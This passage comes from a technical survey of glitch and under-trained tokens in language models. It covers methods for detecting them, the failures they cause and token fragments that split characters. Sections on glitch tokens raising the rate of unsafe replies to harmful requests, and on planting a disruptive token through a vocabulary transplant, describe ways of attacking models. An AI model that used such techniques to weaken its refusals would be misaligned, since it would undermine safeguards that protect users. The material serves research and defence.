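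A text-only attacker can produce fragments like these by typing " TheNitrome" and stopping there. For other under-trained tokens, the preceding text affects whether the tokenizer produces them. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allows a token to begin with a tab or a dollar sign, and Land and Bartolo point out that an extra space before such a token changes how the text is split.

### Traces in the embeddings

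Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo wanted to find likely under-trained tokens from the weights alone, based on how training changes the two embedding matrices.

At each position in the training text, the model computes a vector h, and the score of token i is h · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the token's row in the output matrix. The standard loss is −log p of the correct next token. Its gradient with respect to wᵢ is (pᵢ − cᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and cᵢ is 1 if that token was correct and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate η, plain gradient descent changes the row as follows:

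wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(pᵢ − cᵢ)h

If token i never occurs in the training text, cᵢ is always 0. Each step then subtracts a small multiple of h from the token's row, which moves the row away from the vector the model has just computed. The rows of all the other tokens that never occur are updated with the same vectors h, so they drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average h. Land and Bartolo add that a shared direction helps the model give all of these tokens very low scores at once. They call this account a working hypothesis.

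To measure the direction, they start from tokens that are almost certainly untrained. Many vocabularies contain numbered placeholders for future use, and tokenizers often have tokens for the byte values 245 to 255, which never occur in UTF-8 text. The average of these tokens' output rows is the reference vector u, and the indicator for token i is its cosine distance from u:

distance(i) = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (|wᵢ| |u|)

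The bars stand for the length of a vector. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

In an invented example, each output row has two entries, and the rows for two unused placeholders are (−1.8, 0.3) and (−2.2, −0.3). Their average is u = (−2, 0), which has length 2.

| Token | Output row | Length | Row · u | Cosine distance |
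|---|---|---|---|---|
| xqzt | (−2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| thrum | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| river | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | −3.0 | 1.60 |

The row for "xqzt" points in almost the same direction as those of the placeholders, so it is the obvious candidate for an under-trained token. "Thrum" could be a word that occurred a few times. The comparison uses only direction, so "river" is far from the reference even though its row is as long as that of "xqzt".

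The input matrix gives a simpler signal that needs no reference tokens. An unused token's row either keeps its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if the developer applies weight decay, which reduces all weights slightly at every step. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length of their input rows if the model has separate input and output matrices. Some models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, use one matrix for both input and output. Their unused rows still change with every prediction, so Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance instead.

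Both indicators depend on training details that developers often don't document. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related sets of open models, apply weight decay only to rows in current use, so the rows of unused tokens don't shrink to zero, although their length is still a good predictor. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay on its embeddings, so only the output matrix was informative.

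### Confirming the candidates

A suspicious embedding doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token. Land and Bartolo therefore take the 2% of tokens that rank highest on the indicator and test each with three repetitive prompts. In the first, a device has copied the token about twenty times and is about to copy it again. In the second, an assistant explains the meaning of an odd string and repeats it in the reply. The third repeats the token over and over. The model gives an ordinary token a high probability of coming next in these prompts. Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

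The test leaves out tokens that stand for only part of a character. It also leaves out unreachable tokens, because no text prompt can contain them. A token can be unreachable without being under-trained, although the two problems often occur together. In OLMo's tokenizer, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which had occurred in the training data. They trace this partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

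OLMo's developers shared how many times each token had occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators directly. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts for both very rare and very common tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 suitable tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the top 993 candidates (2% of the tokens) had already confirmed 175 of them (92%). The other 48,582 tokens contained only 16 more, about one in 3,000.

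More than four fifths of the top candidates passed the test. Some of them may still cause trouble, since Land and Bartolo deliberately made the threshold strict and report that tokens which clear it can still produce wrong output. The test can also wrongly flag well-trained tokens. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, and a marker that occurs only in the input gets a tiny output probability even if it is well trained.

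The 2% cut-off suits OLMo better than it does some other models. In Qwen1.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%) failed the test. Many more tokens further down the ranking would probably fail too, so 2,450 is best read as a minimum.

Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the weights of closed models, so they hid suspicious strings in a list of made-up passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing anything. All the pre-GPT-4o OpenAI models they tested failed on many strings that are under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. They also found under-trained tokens in GPT-4o, which has a new tokenizer. Some candidate strings caused failures in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

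### One tokenizer, several models

Models that share a tokenizer provide the clearest evidence that the mismatch in data matters. The table shows how many tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed among the top 2%.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 993 |
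| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection of text, the Pile, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo has the same tokenizer but different training data, and 178 failed (175 to 179, depending on the indicator). GPT-J and Phi-2 also reuse another model's tokenizer, and both have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. The additional ones include " SolidGoldMagikarp".

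OLMo, GPT-NeoX and Pythia use the same tokenizer, but OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX and almost 13 times as many as Pythia, which is closer to it in size. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in size, training length and software. Size, or something that varies with it, evidently matters. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but the smaller model failed on 3,161 candidates and the larger one on 800. Even so, the gap between OLMo and the other two models is hard to explain without differences in their training data.

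### Clustering and gradient search

Two other methods look for tokens that a model handles badly, whatever the reason. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that such tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, and used this to build a detection tool called GlitchHunter. It connects every token to its nearest neighbours in a graph and divides the graph into clusters. It then tests each cluster for glitch tokens, discards the clusters that seem to have none, and builds a new graph from the rest. It repeats these steps until the graph stops changing.

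Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models. Its precision, the share of reported tokens that were in fact glitch tokens, was as high as 99.44%. Its recall, the share of all glitch tokens that it found, averaged 63.20%, but it used 73% fewer queries than testing the whole vocabulary, a search that typically took over a week in their experiments.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, instead look for tokens that make the model uncertain. The program asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the beginning of the answer, so that the token itself should come next. It then calculates the entropy of the model's prediction at that point:

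H(t) = − sum of p(v) log p(v) over all tokens v

If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. In all ten models tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones.

GlitchMiner avoids computing the entropy for the whole vocabulary by starting from one token and using the gradient there to estimate the entropy of others. This estimate uses the same linear approximation as the searches for adversarial suffixes and is unreliable for distant embeddings, so the program considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. It computes the true entropy of the eight with the highest estimates, tests them, and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

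Wu and colleagues compared the methods by how many glitch tokens each found among the first tokens it proposed, averaged over ten models.

| Method | Among the first 1,000 | Among the first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |
| Land and Bartolo's indicators | 553.9 | 885.6 |
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 93.0 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives precisions of 61%, 55% and 4% for the first 1,000 proposals. Wu and colleagues don't report recall, which would require testing every token. GlitchHunter's 4% is far below the 99.44% in its own paper, but the two figures measure different things. Li and colleagues also count failures to spell a token or give its length, so some tokens that meet their standard don't meet Wu and colleagues'. GlitchHunter was also designed to return clusters, not a ranked list.

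The entropy search is only slightly better on average than ranking tokens by their embeddings, and most of the variation is between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the first 2,000 tokens that either method proposed were glitch tokens. The gap was widest in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GlitchMiner found 319 in the first 1,000 and the embedding indicators found 100. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the base version of that model, so many of the glitch tokens GlitchMiner found there may have a cause other than lack of training. The entropy search should also miss tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT reliably read as "distribute".

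### Why the counts differ

Land and Bartolo conclude that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. *GlitchPatch*, an October 2026 paper by Tang, Qi and colleagues on repairing glitch tokens, classifies a much larger share of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, 17.17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B. It counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of three tasks introduced by Li and colleagues: repeating the token, spelling it out character by character, and saying how many characters it has.

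The 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both have vocabularies of 128,256 tokens, so comparing them shows how much detection depends on the test.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | probability below 1% in all three repetition prompts | top 2% by embedding | 556 | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | wrong repetition in all three prompts | first 2,000 found by search | 1,164 | 0.9% |
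| Tang and colleagues | wrong repetition | all | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | wrong repetition or spelling | all | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | wrong repetition, spelling or length | all | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Spelling and length account for just under half of the highest figure. Without them, Tang and colleagues still count 9.1%, about twenty times as many as Land and Bartolo do. For Qwen3.8-27B, repetition alone gives 16,884 tokens, or 6.8% of the vocabulary.

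The rest of the gap has several likely causes. Tang and colleagues test every vocabulary entry, including tokens for partial characters. They also require an exact match, whereas Land and Bartolo only require the model to give the correct token a probability above 1%. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a more familiar one 40% will produce the wrong token and fail the exact match, but it will pass Land and Bartolo's test. A reply that drops the space at the start of a token would presumably fail an exact match too. Land and Bartolo varied the quotation marks and spaces in their prompts to avoid this problem. Finally, Tang and colleagues test chat models with a plain instruction, while Land and Bartolo give base models many examples to copy. No study has separated these effects by changing one at a time.

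Many of the additional tokens are probably well trained. They resemble the 241 "merely confused" tokens from 2023, which made up almost two thirds of the original 374. A model may have been trained on "bsite" many times as part of a longer word but almost never trained to produce it alone. The glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues discuss in detail include "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure".

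The length task is the least convincing evidence of poor training because it seems to depend heavily on the model's general ability, in addition to anything specific to the token. Tang and colleagues argue that failures can't simply reflect a general inability to count, since models pass the task on at least 80% of their vocabulary. But models of different sizes with the same tokenizer give quite different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5,447 tokens fail only this task, compared with 2,390 in the 70B version. The number of tokens that fail repetition falls much less, from 11,733 to 10,049.

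Li and colleagues' data make it difficult to equate glitch tokens with rare ones. They collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models and counted how often these occur in widely used instruction and conversation datasets. On average, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the tokens in these datasets. For the chat model Vicuna-13B, the share was 3.7% in one collection of ChatGPT conversations, the kind of data its developers had trained it on. Tokens that common in a model's training data can hardly be under-trained. The paper's definition of a glitch token is not entirely clear. According to the introduction, the repetition task alone identified the 7,895 tokens, but according to the methods section, a token qualifies if the model fails any of the three tasks on it.

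The broader group of glitch tokens also varies between models. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat share a tokenizer, but Li and colleagues found that only about a third of their glitch tokens overlap. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the overlap was 65%.

The embedding indicators estimate how much training a token received, and the strict repetition test shows whether the model can use the token at all. The three tasks measure more than this, including how well the model knows the characters inside a token it may have seen often. They set a reasonable standard for a developer who wants a model to copy product names or code correctly. But an attacker exploiting a gap in training has far fewer tokens to choose from, probably closer to the 0.4% in the first row of the table than to the 17.2% in the last.

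## What glitch tokens do to model output

A glitch token can cause different errors in different models. The string " davidjl" is a single token in both GPT-3's vocabulary and the newer one that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to repeat it and got "justice". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 turned it into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Like " SolidGoldMagikarp", the string probably comes from r/counting, where a user called davidjl123 wrote 163,477 posts.

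### Types of failure

Li and colleagues sorted the replies to their 7,895 glitch tokens into five types. The table shows the percentage of failed repetitions that fell into each type for four of their seven models. Text-davinci-003 is a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

| Type of reply | Text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 12.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 27.3 |
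| Unrelated text | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| Repeating or querying the request | 24.4 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Random characters | 53.2 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 29.7 |
| Declining the task | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the mildest type of failure, the model misspells the token. GPT-3.5, for instance, repeated "romatic" as "romantic". In the second type, the model produces unrelated text. This type includes the strange substitutions that made glitch tokens famous, but it accounts for less than 1% of GPT-4's failures. For example, GPT-4 replaced "NoArgsConstructor" with "NoSuchElementException", another name from Java code. In the third type, the model behaves as if the token were missing. When asked to spell "ContainerGap", GPT-4 replied that the question contained no string.

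Random characters are the most common reply to a repetition request in all seven models. They occur when the token consists entirely of symbols, and some of these failures may happen only because the model misjudges where the quoted string begins and ends. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a blog post on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that appeared about two months after Rumbelow and Watkins' discovery, leaves out tokens with punctuation for this reason. The post covers tokens 98,000 to 99,999 of the newer vocabulary and reports only three that the models could not repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". Many others, such as "legalArgumentException", caused trouble only when the models had to spell them.

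The last type hardly belongs on the list, because Li and colleagues' example is GPT-4 refusing to repeat an offensive word, which is what refusal training is meant to produce.

Glitch tokens also cause errors when a model has to explain or use a string. Text-davinci-003 could answer a question about the game studio Nitrome, but when Li and colleagues deleted the space in "The Nitrome", it wrote about curry dishes. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues report that a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome". *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that the models variously took " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

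Insults and endless repetition are less well documented. Li and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 answered one string of punctuation by calling the user an idiot. They had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the insult was not a result of random sampling. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "enschapp" with "decesssessessessesspess", which looks like the start of a loop. Without a length limit, replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, but long replies are not necessarily repetitive.

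### What happens inside the model

These models are transformers, which process the embeddings of a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. A head computes a vector q for the current position and a vector k for every position so far, and uses them to decide how much each position counts:

weight of position j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / sum of exp(q · kᵢ / √d) over all positions i so far

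where d is the length of the vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the models discussed here, the MLP computes two lists of numbers from that vector, z₁ and z₂, and multiplies them entry by entry after passing z₁ through a function σ:

σ(z₁) × z₂

The first factor acts as a gate that determines how much of each entry in z₂ gets through.

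In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared a model's attention weights and MLP values on glitch tokens and normal tokens. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and counted 6,425 failures. They then recorded both sets of values from the model's first pass over the prompts containing these tokens and over an equal number containing normal tokens.

In some attention heads, the weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were much more irregular. The MLP values for normal tokens formed a compact cluster, but those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. Two other models gave similar results. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. The gap was much smaller in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where typical values were about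 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

To see where the difference arises, Zhang and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance at each layer of Llama. This is the average distance that values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The Wasserstein distance was larger in the later layers, especially from layer 19 to the last layer, 31. They conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network.

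That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues chose the glitch tokens because the model answered wrongly when given them, so the layers that prepare the answer would differ whatever the cause. The two groups of tokens probably also contain different kinds of text. Li and colleagues found that 46% of the same model's glitch tokens include characters outside the basic English set, such as é, while Zhang and colleagues picked their normal tokens at random. Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment is better evidence of a causal role. Moving the MLP values back into the normal range corrected about half of the glitch tokens in five models, though only 25% in Tang and colleagues' later test on ten models.

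### Is it the token or the string?

The usual explanation is that the model never learned what the token's embedding stands for. *SmartyHeaderCode* suggests another, that the model fails to process the string because the string as a whole is so unlikely. For example, the token "innitus" almost always follows a "t" in training text, so a prompt where it appears alone is unusual even if the token is well trained.

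The post tested this on GPT-2 by repeatedly choosing the least likely next token while excluding known glitch tokens. GPT-2 failed to repeat the resulting string, although it could repeat a string of random letters that was the same length and had far more tokens. This is suggestive, but it is one example on an old model. The post found no comparably convincing string for GPT-4, which repeated the invented word "blasphournemouth" by itself without difficulty.

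Splitting a glitch token's string into different tokens usually helps, so the string itself is not the whole problem. GPT-4's tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common tokens, and GPT-4 handles the name without trouble. Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that decode to the same text, choosing the best replacement for each one. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models then passed the tests for repetition, spelling and length. Simply undoing the last merge that formed each token worked for only 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it. Many of these strings evidently remain difficult when split in the most obvious way, so their unfamiliarity may also contribute.

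*Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares how GPT-4o and GPT-4 respond when asked to write a sentence containing each of 166 Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary, many of them advertising phrases. GPT-4 has a different tokenizer, which often splits these phrases into many more tokens. The paper then repeats the test with the phrases cut into separate words.

| Model | Sentences containing the full phrase | Same, with the phrase cut into words |
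|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 80.7% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o wrote a sentence about learning new vocabulary when given a token that means "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day". Splitting the phrases improved GPT-4's results by 10 percentage points, so it makes the task somewhat easier for any model. It improved GPT-4o's results by 39 points, and GPT-4o's long tokens probably account for most of the difference.

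The failure could also occur at the output end. In a comment on *SmartyHeaderCode*, a reader suggests that models stop abruptly because the glitch token's probability is so low that they output the end-of-reply marker instead. This fits Land and Bartolo's account of how training pushes down the output rows of unused tokens. The reader's suggestion can't explain the curry dishes, though, because text-davinci-003 did not need to produce "TheNitrome" to answer a question about the studio.

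### How far the damage spreads

A glitch token would be a powerful trigger if it confused the model about everything else in the prompt. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models on more realistic tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after they replaced the token IDs, with the text unchanged.

| Task | Original IDs | Replacement IDs |
|---|---|---|
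| Answer a question about something with the token in its name | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Copy a sentence containing the token | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| Complete code that uses the token as a name | 52.6 | 68.3 |

The gains of 16 to 26 points are the best estimate of the harm these tokens do. The remaining errors include cases where the replacement didn't fix the token and cases where the model may not know the name.

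All three tasks require the model to use the glitch token itself. In another test, Tang and colleagues put a glitch token in a sentence and asked about the surrounding words. Three models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly with the original IDs and 89.3% with the replacements. Tang and colleagues also searched four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming for problems containing a replaceable glitch token. They found 489 such cases across the ten models, and the replacement changed whether the answer was right in seven of them.

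Glitch tokens have some effect on the text that follows them. When Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, the replacement reduced the loss by an average of 3.8%. But in ordinary tasks the damage is mostly limited to the token itself and any answer that depends on it.

### Do glitch tokens weaken refusals?

Tang and colleagues also tested safety by giving each of three models 1,000 harmful requests, every one containing a randomly chosen glitch token. GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the replies were unsafe, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

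| Model | With glitch token | After replacing its ID |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 6.1 |

*GlitchPatch* doesn't report results for the same requests without the glitch tokens. Models sometimes comply with ordinary harmful requests, so the 23.4% doesn't show how much the tokens contributed. The second column partly makes up for this missing baseline, because it keeps the text the same and changes only the token IDs. With 1,000 requests per model, a drop of 17 points is far too large to be chance, so the IDs matter in this set-up.

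However, the 6.1% isn't a baseline for ordinary requests, because the repaired prompts still contain an odd string, now split into tokens in a non-canonical way, and some glitch tokens had no working replacement. A proper comparison would include the plain request and the same request with a rare but ordinary word in place of the glitch token.

It is also unclear whether the unsafe replies result from the model misreading the token. Tang and colleagues tested two other repair methods on the same prompts. GlitchCleaner fixed an average of 73% of the glitch tokens in these three models but left 15.6% of the replies unsafe, while GlitchEdit fixed 60% but left 8.8% unsafe. If misreading were the only cause, the method that fixed more tokens should have prevented more unsafe replies. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly.

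*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports a far stronger effect. It gives an average unsafe rate of 96.36% with glitch tokens and 2.87% after repair with GlitchEdit. *GlitchPatch* follows the earlier test and describes its result as reproducing it, but its rate is only about a quarter as high. The choice of models, requests or tokens could explain the difference. *GlitchPatch* sampled from all the tokens that failed any of its three tasks, and most of those are probably well trained.

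The earlier paper also reports that the effect transfers to other model families, tokenizers and commercial systems, including moderation systems. Transfer between tokenizers is surprising if the glitch token itself causes the effect, because another tokenizer will usually split the string into ordinary tokens, as GPT-4's does with " SolidGoldMagikarp". A few strings, like " davidjl", are glitch tokens in more than one vocabulary. For other strings, the transferred effect must come from something else, such as the strangeness of the text or the wording of the request around it. A control with ordinary words in place of the glitch tokens would also help identify the cause here.

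### Disrupting an output and steering it

An attacker can disrupt an answer by making it wrong in any way, but steering requires a particular output. Searches for universal triggers optimize for a chosen output, whereas an attacker can't choose what a glitch token does, because its effect depends on accidents of training. An attacker could try a list of glitch tokens in search of a useful substitution, but one like "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" has little use. The safety tests come closest to steering, since the request specifies the content and the token only has to weaken the refusal.

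Disrupting a model's output is easier. A glitch token in a product name or database field can corrupt the answer about that item. It can also lead to replies more than three times the usual length, which cost more to generate. garak, a program that scans language models for security weaknesses, includes a test with 100 likely glitch tokens. Its documentation claims only that these tokens make a model's performance less stable.

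Glitch tokens are also less universal than the triggers found by search. One such trigger, the word "nobody", made classifiers fail on almost every entailment pair. A glitch token causes errors in many prompts, but mainly when the task involves that token, and the prompt's wording can matter. GPT-3.5 could spell "APolynomial" correctly even though it had trouble repeating it. One reader of *SmartyHeaderCode* could not reproduce the failures with "APolynomial" and "SmartyHeaderCode" in GPT-3.5, while another got "AndHashCode" in reply to "SmartyHeaderCode".

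Models with the same tokenizer share only some of their glitch tokens, as the two Llama 2 chat models showed. Li and colleagues found an overlap of only 42% between Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, which are also the same size. Even a shared glitch token may produce different errors in different models, as " davidjl" does. Most glitch tokens disappear when the tokenizer changes. OpenAI's change of vocabulary removed almost all the known GPT-3 glitch tokens, although it introduced new ones.

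### Tokens planted through a vocabulary transplant

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who can edit a model's files can deliberately create a disruptive token. Developers sometimes transplant tokens from one open model, the donor, into another, the recipient, which has a different vocabulary. The software describes each new token's donor embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of tokens that both models share, then applies the same weights to the recipient's embeddings of those shared tokens. Because the two models arrange their embeddings differently, Liu and colleagues could design a token that the donor almost never produces but the recipient produces constantly. They targeted 13 recipient models with one donor, Gemma-2-2B, adding a separate token for each. In eight of them, the planted token appeared in more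 than 99% of outputs on average, while the donor produced it in no more than 3% of outputs on any set of prompts. In another pairing, the recipient produced nothing but the planted token. The attacker also chooses the text that the token stands for, so this is a limited form of steering. The attack requires control over the donor's vocabulary and a developer who transplants the token, but it doesn't need a trigger in the user's text because the token appears in response to ordinary prompts.

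### Reports on recent models

Tang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on current open models. Of the ten models they tested, the six with model cards from 2026 failed to repeat between 6.8% and 9.0% of the tokens in their vocabularies. The much older Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 failed on 9.6%. These figures use the broad definition of a glitch token, so they don't measure how many tokens are severely under-trained. Still, they give little sign that the problem is disappearing.

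*GlitchPatch* also states that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing one online post for each and giving no failure rates. The title of the GPT-5 post, by Lennart Finke, refers to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The source for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an "infinite token repetition loop" in ChatGPT. A loop can have many causes, so the symptom alone doesn't show that a glitch token was responsible.

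*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in Claude Opus 5. A user called Hruss found that a short phrase announcing text "below", followed by a dash and nothing else, produced very strange replies. Hruss first suspected that Claude was showing other people's prompts, but came to think that it was continuing the user's message, as a model without chat training would. When asked where the text came from, Claude consistently attributed it to the user's prompt.

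Austin's Nerdy Things, a technology blog, sent 649 punctuation-only prompts to Claude Opus 5 and put one result in the title of its post, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. The post quotes another user's suggestion that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished. The effect isn't fully reliable. When Pollak tried the original phrase in *What Claude saw below*, Claude at first replied that nothing had arrived. The phrase consists of very common words, so an under-trained token is an unlikely cause. The problem more probably lies in how the model recognises the end of the user's turn.

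## Partial, invisible and lookalike characters

Even well-trained tokens can cause errors in a model if they almost never appeared side by side in its training data. Tokens that hold only part of a character are especially prone to this, because they make sense only together with their neighbours.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes the character has. A value from 224 to 239, for example, begins a three-byte character. The remaining bytes are continuation bytes, which lie between 128 and 191 and cannot represent a character by themselves. Byte-level BPE joins whichever adjacent bytes occur together most often, even if the resulting token ends in the middle of a character.

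Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, give the example of अग्निमीळे, the opening of the Rigveda in Devanagari, the script used for Sanskrit and Hindi. It consists of nine Unicode characters, some of them vowel signs, with three bytes each. Six of the nine begin with the bytes 224 164, but no character occurs twice. In longer texts, too, this pair of bytes is more common than any single letter that contains it, so BPE merges it early and may never add the third byte. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits the first letter, अ, like this:

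| Unit | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The letter अ | 224 164 133 |
| First token | 224 164 |
| Second token | 133 |

The whole string takes 12 tokens, and only two of them are complete characters.

The token 224 164 can begin any of 64 characters, and the byte 133 can end thousands. The model can identify the letter only by combining the two. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this makes partial tokens fragile. Such a token can occur only next to tokens that complete its character, so the model sees it with a limited range of neighbours. The characters it could belong to may have nothing in common, so its embedding can't carry much meaning. Jang and colleagues found 1,224 partial tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, just under 1%, and similar shares in four other vocabularies.

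Byte-fallback tokenizers largely avoid the problem. Their ordinary tokens contain only complete characters, and a separate set of single-byte tokens covers any character the vocabulary lacks. Firestone and colleagues classify the tokenizers of Llama 2 and the first three generations of Gemma as byte-fallback, and those of Llama 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 as byte-level.

Even a byte-level vocabulary may have gaps. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, reports that three tokenizers its developers trained on English text lacked some of the 256 byte values. The training software had added only the bytes that occurred in the training text, so these tokenizers cannot represent any character that needs a missing byte. Land and Bartolo found a similar gap in StarCoder2, which has no token for the byte 241. If that byte occurs in the input, the tokenizer substitutes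 the end-of-document control token. Unicode has not yet assigned any character that uses this byte, so ordinary text doesn't cause the substitution.

### Improbable bigrams

To test whether partial tokens are fragile, Jang and colleagues built pairs of them that a model is unlikely to have seen together, which they call improbable bigrams. One pair spells ट能, a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. The letter has the bytes 224 164 159 and the Chinese character has 232 131 189, but the tokenizer cuts the six bytes in an awkward place:

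224 164 | 159 232 131 189

The second token probably comes from words like the Chinese 功能 and the Japanese 機能. Both mean "function", and in both the character before 能 ends in the byte 159. This token would rarely complete a Devanagari letter in a model's training data.

To find such pairs, a program first counts the bytes each partial token lacks at its end or has extra at its beginning. The token 224 164 lacks one byte and the other token has one extra, so they fit together. The program then keeps only the pairs that produce the same tokens when decoded to text and tokenized again, so that an attacker who can only submit text can use them. Finally, it selects pairs whose text mixes scripts, since such text is unlikely to occur in training data.

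To rule out under-trained tokens as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators and discarded the less-trained half. They formed as many as 100 pairs per model from the rest. For comparison, they matched each pair with two complete tokens trained about as much.

Four prompts tested whether a model could reproduce a phrase. One asked it to repeat the phrase exactly, and two asked what the phrase meant. The last gave it a short Python program with a list of usernames, one of which was the phrase, and asked what the program would print. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model did not reproduce it in any of its four responses.

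Jang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same text split differently. They cut each phrase at character boundaries, encoded the pieces separately and joined the token IDs, so that no token contained parts of two characters. The table gives the percentage of phrases that failed.

| Model | Partial tokens | Complete tokens, other text | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
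| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command-R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

### What the new split shows about the cause

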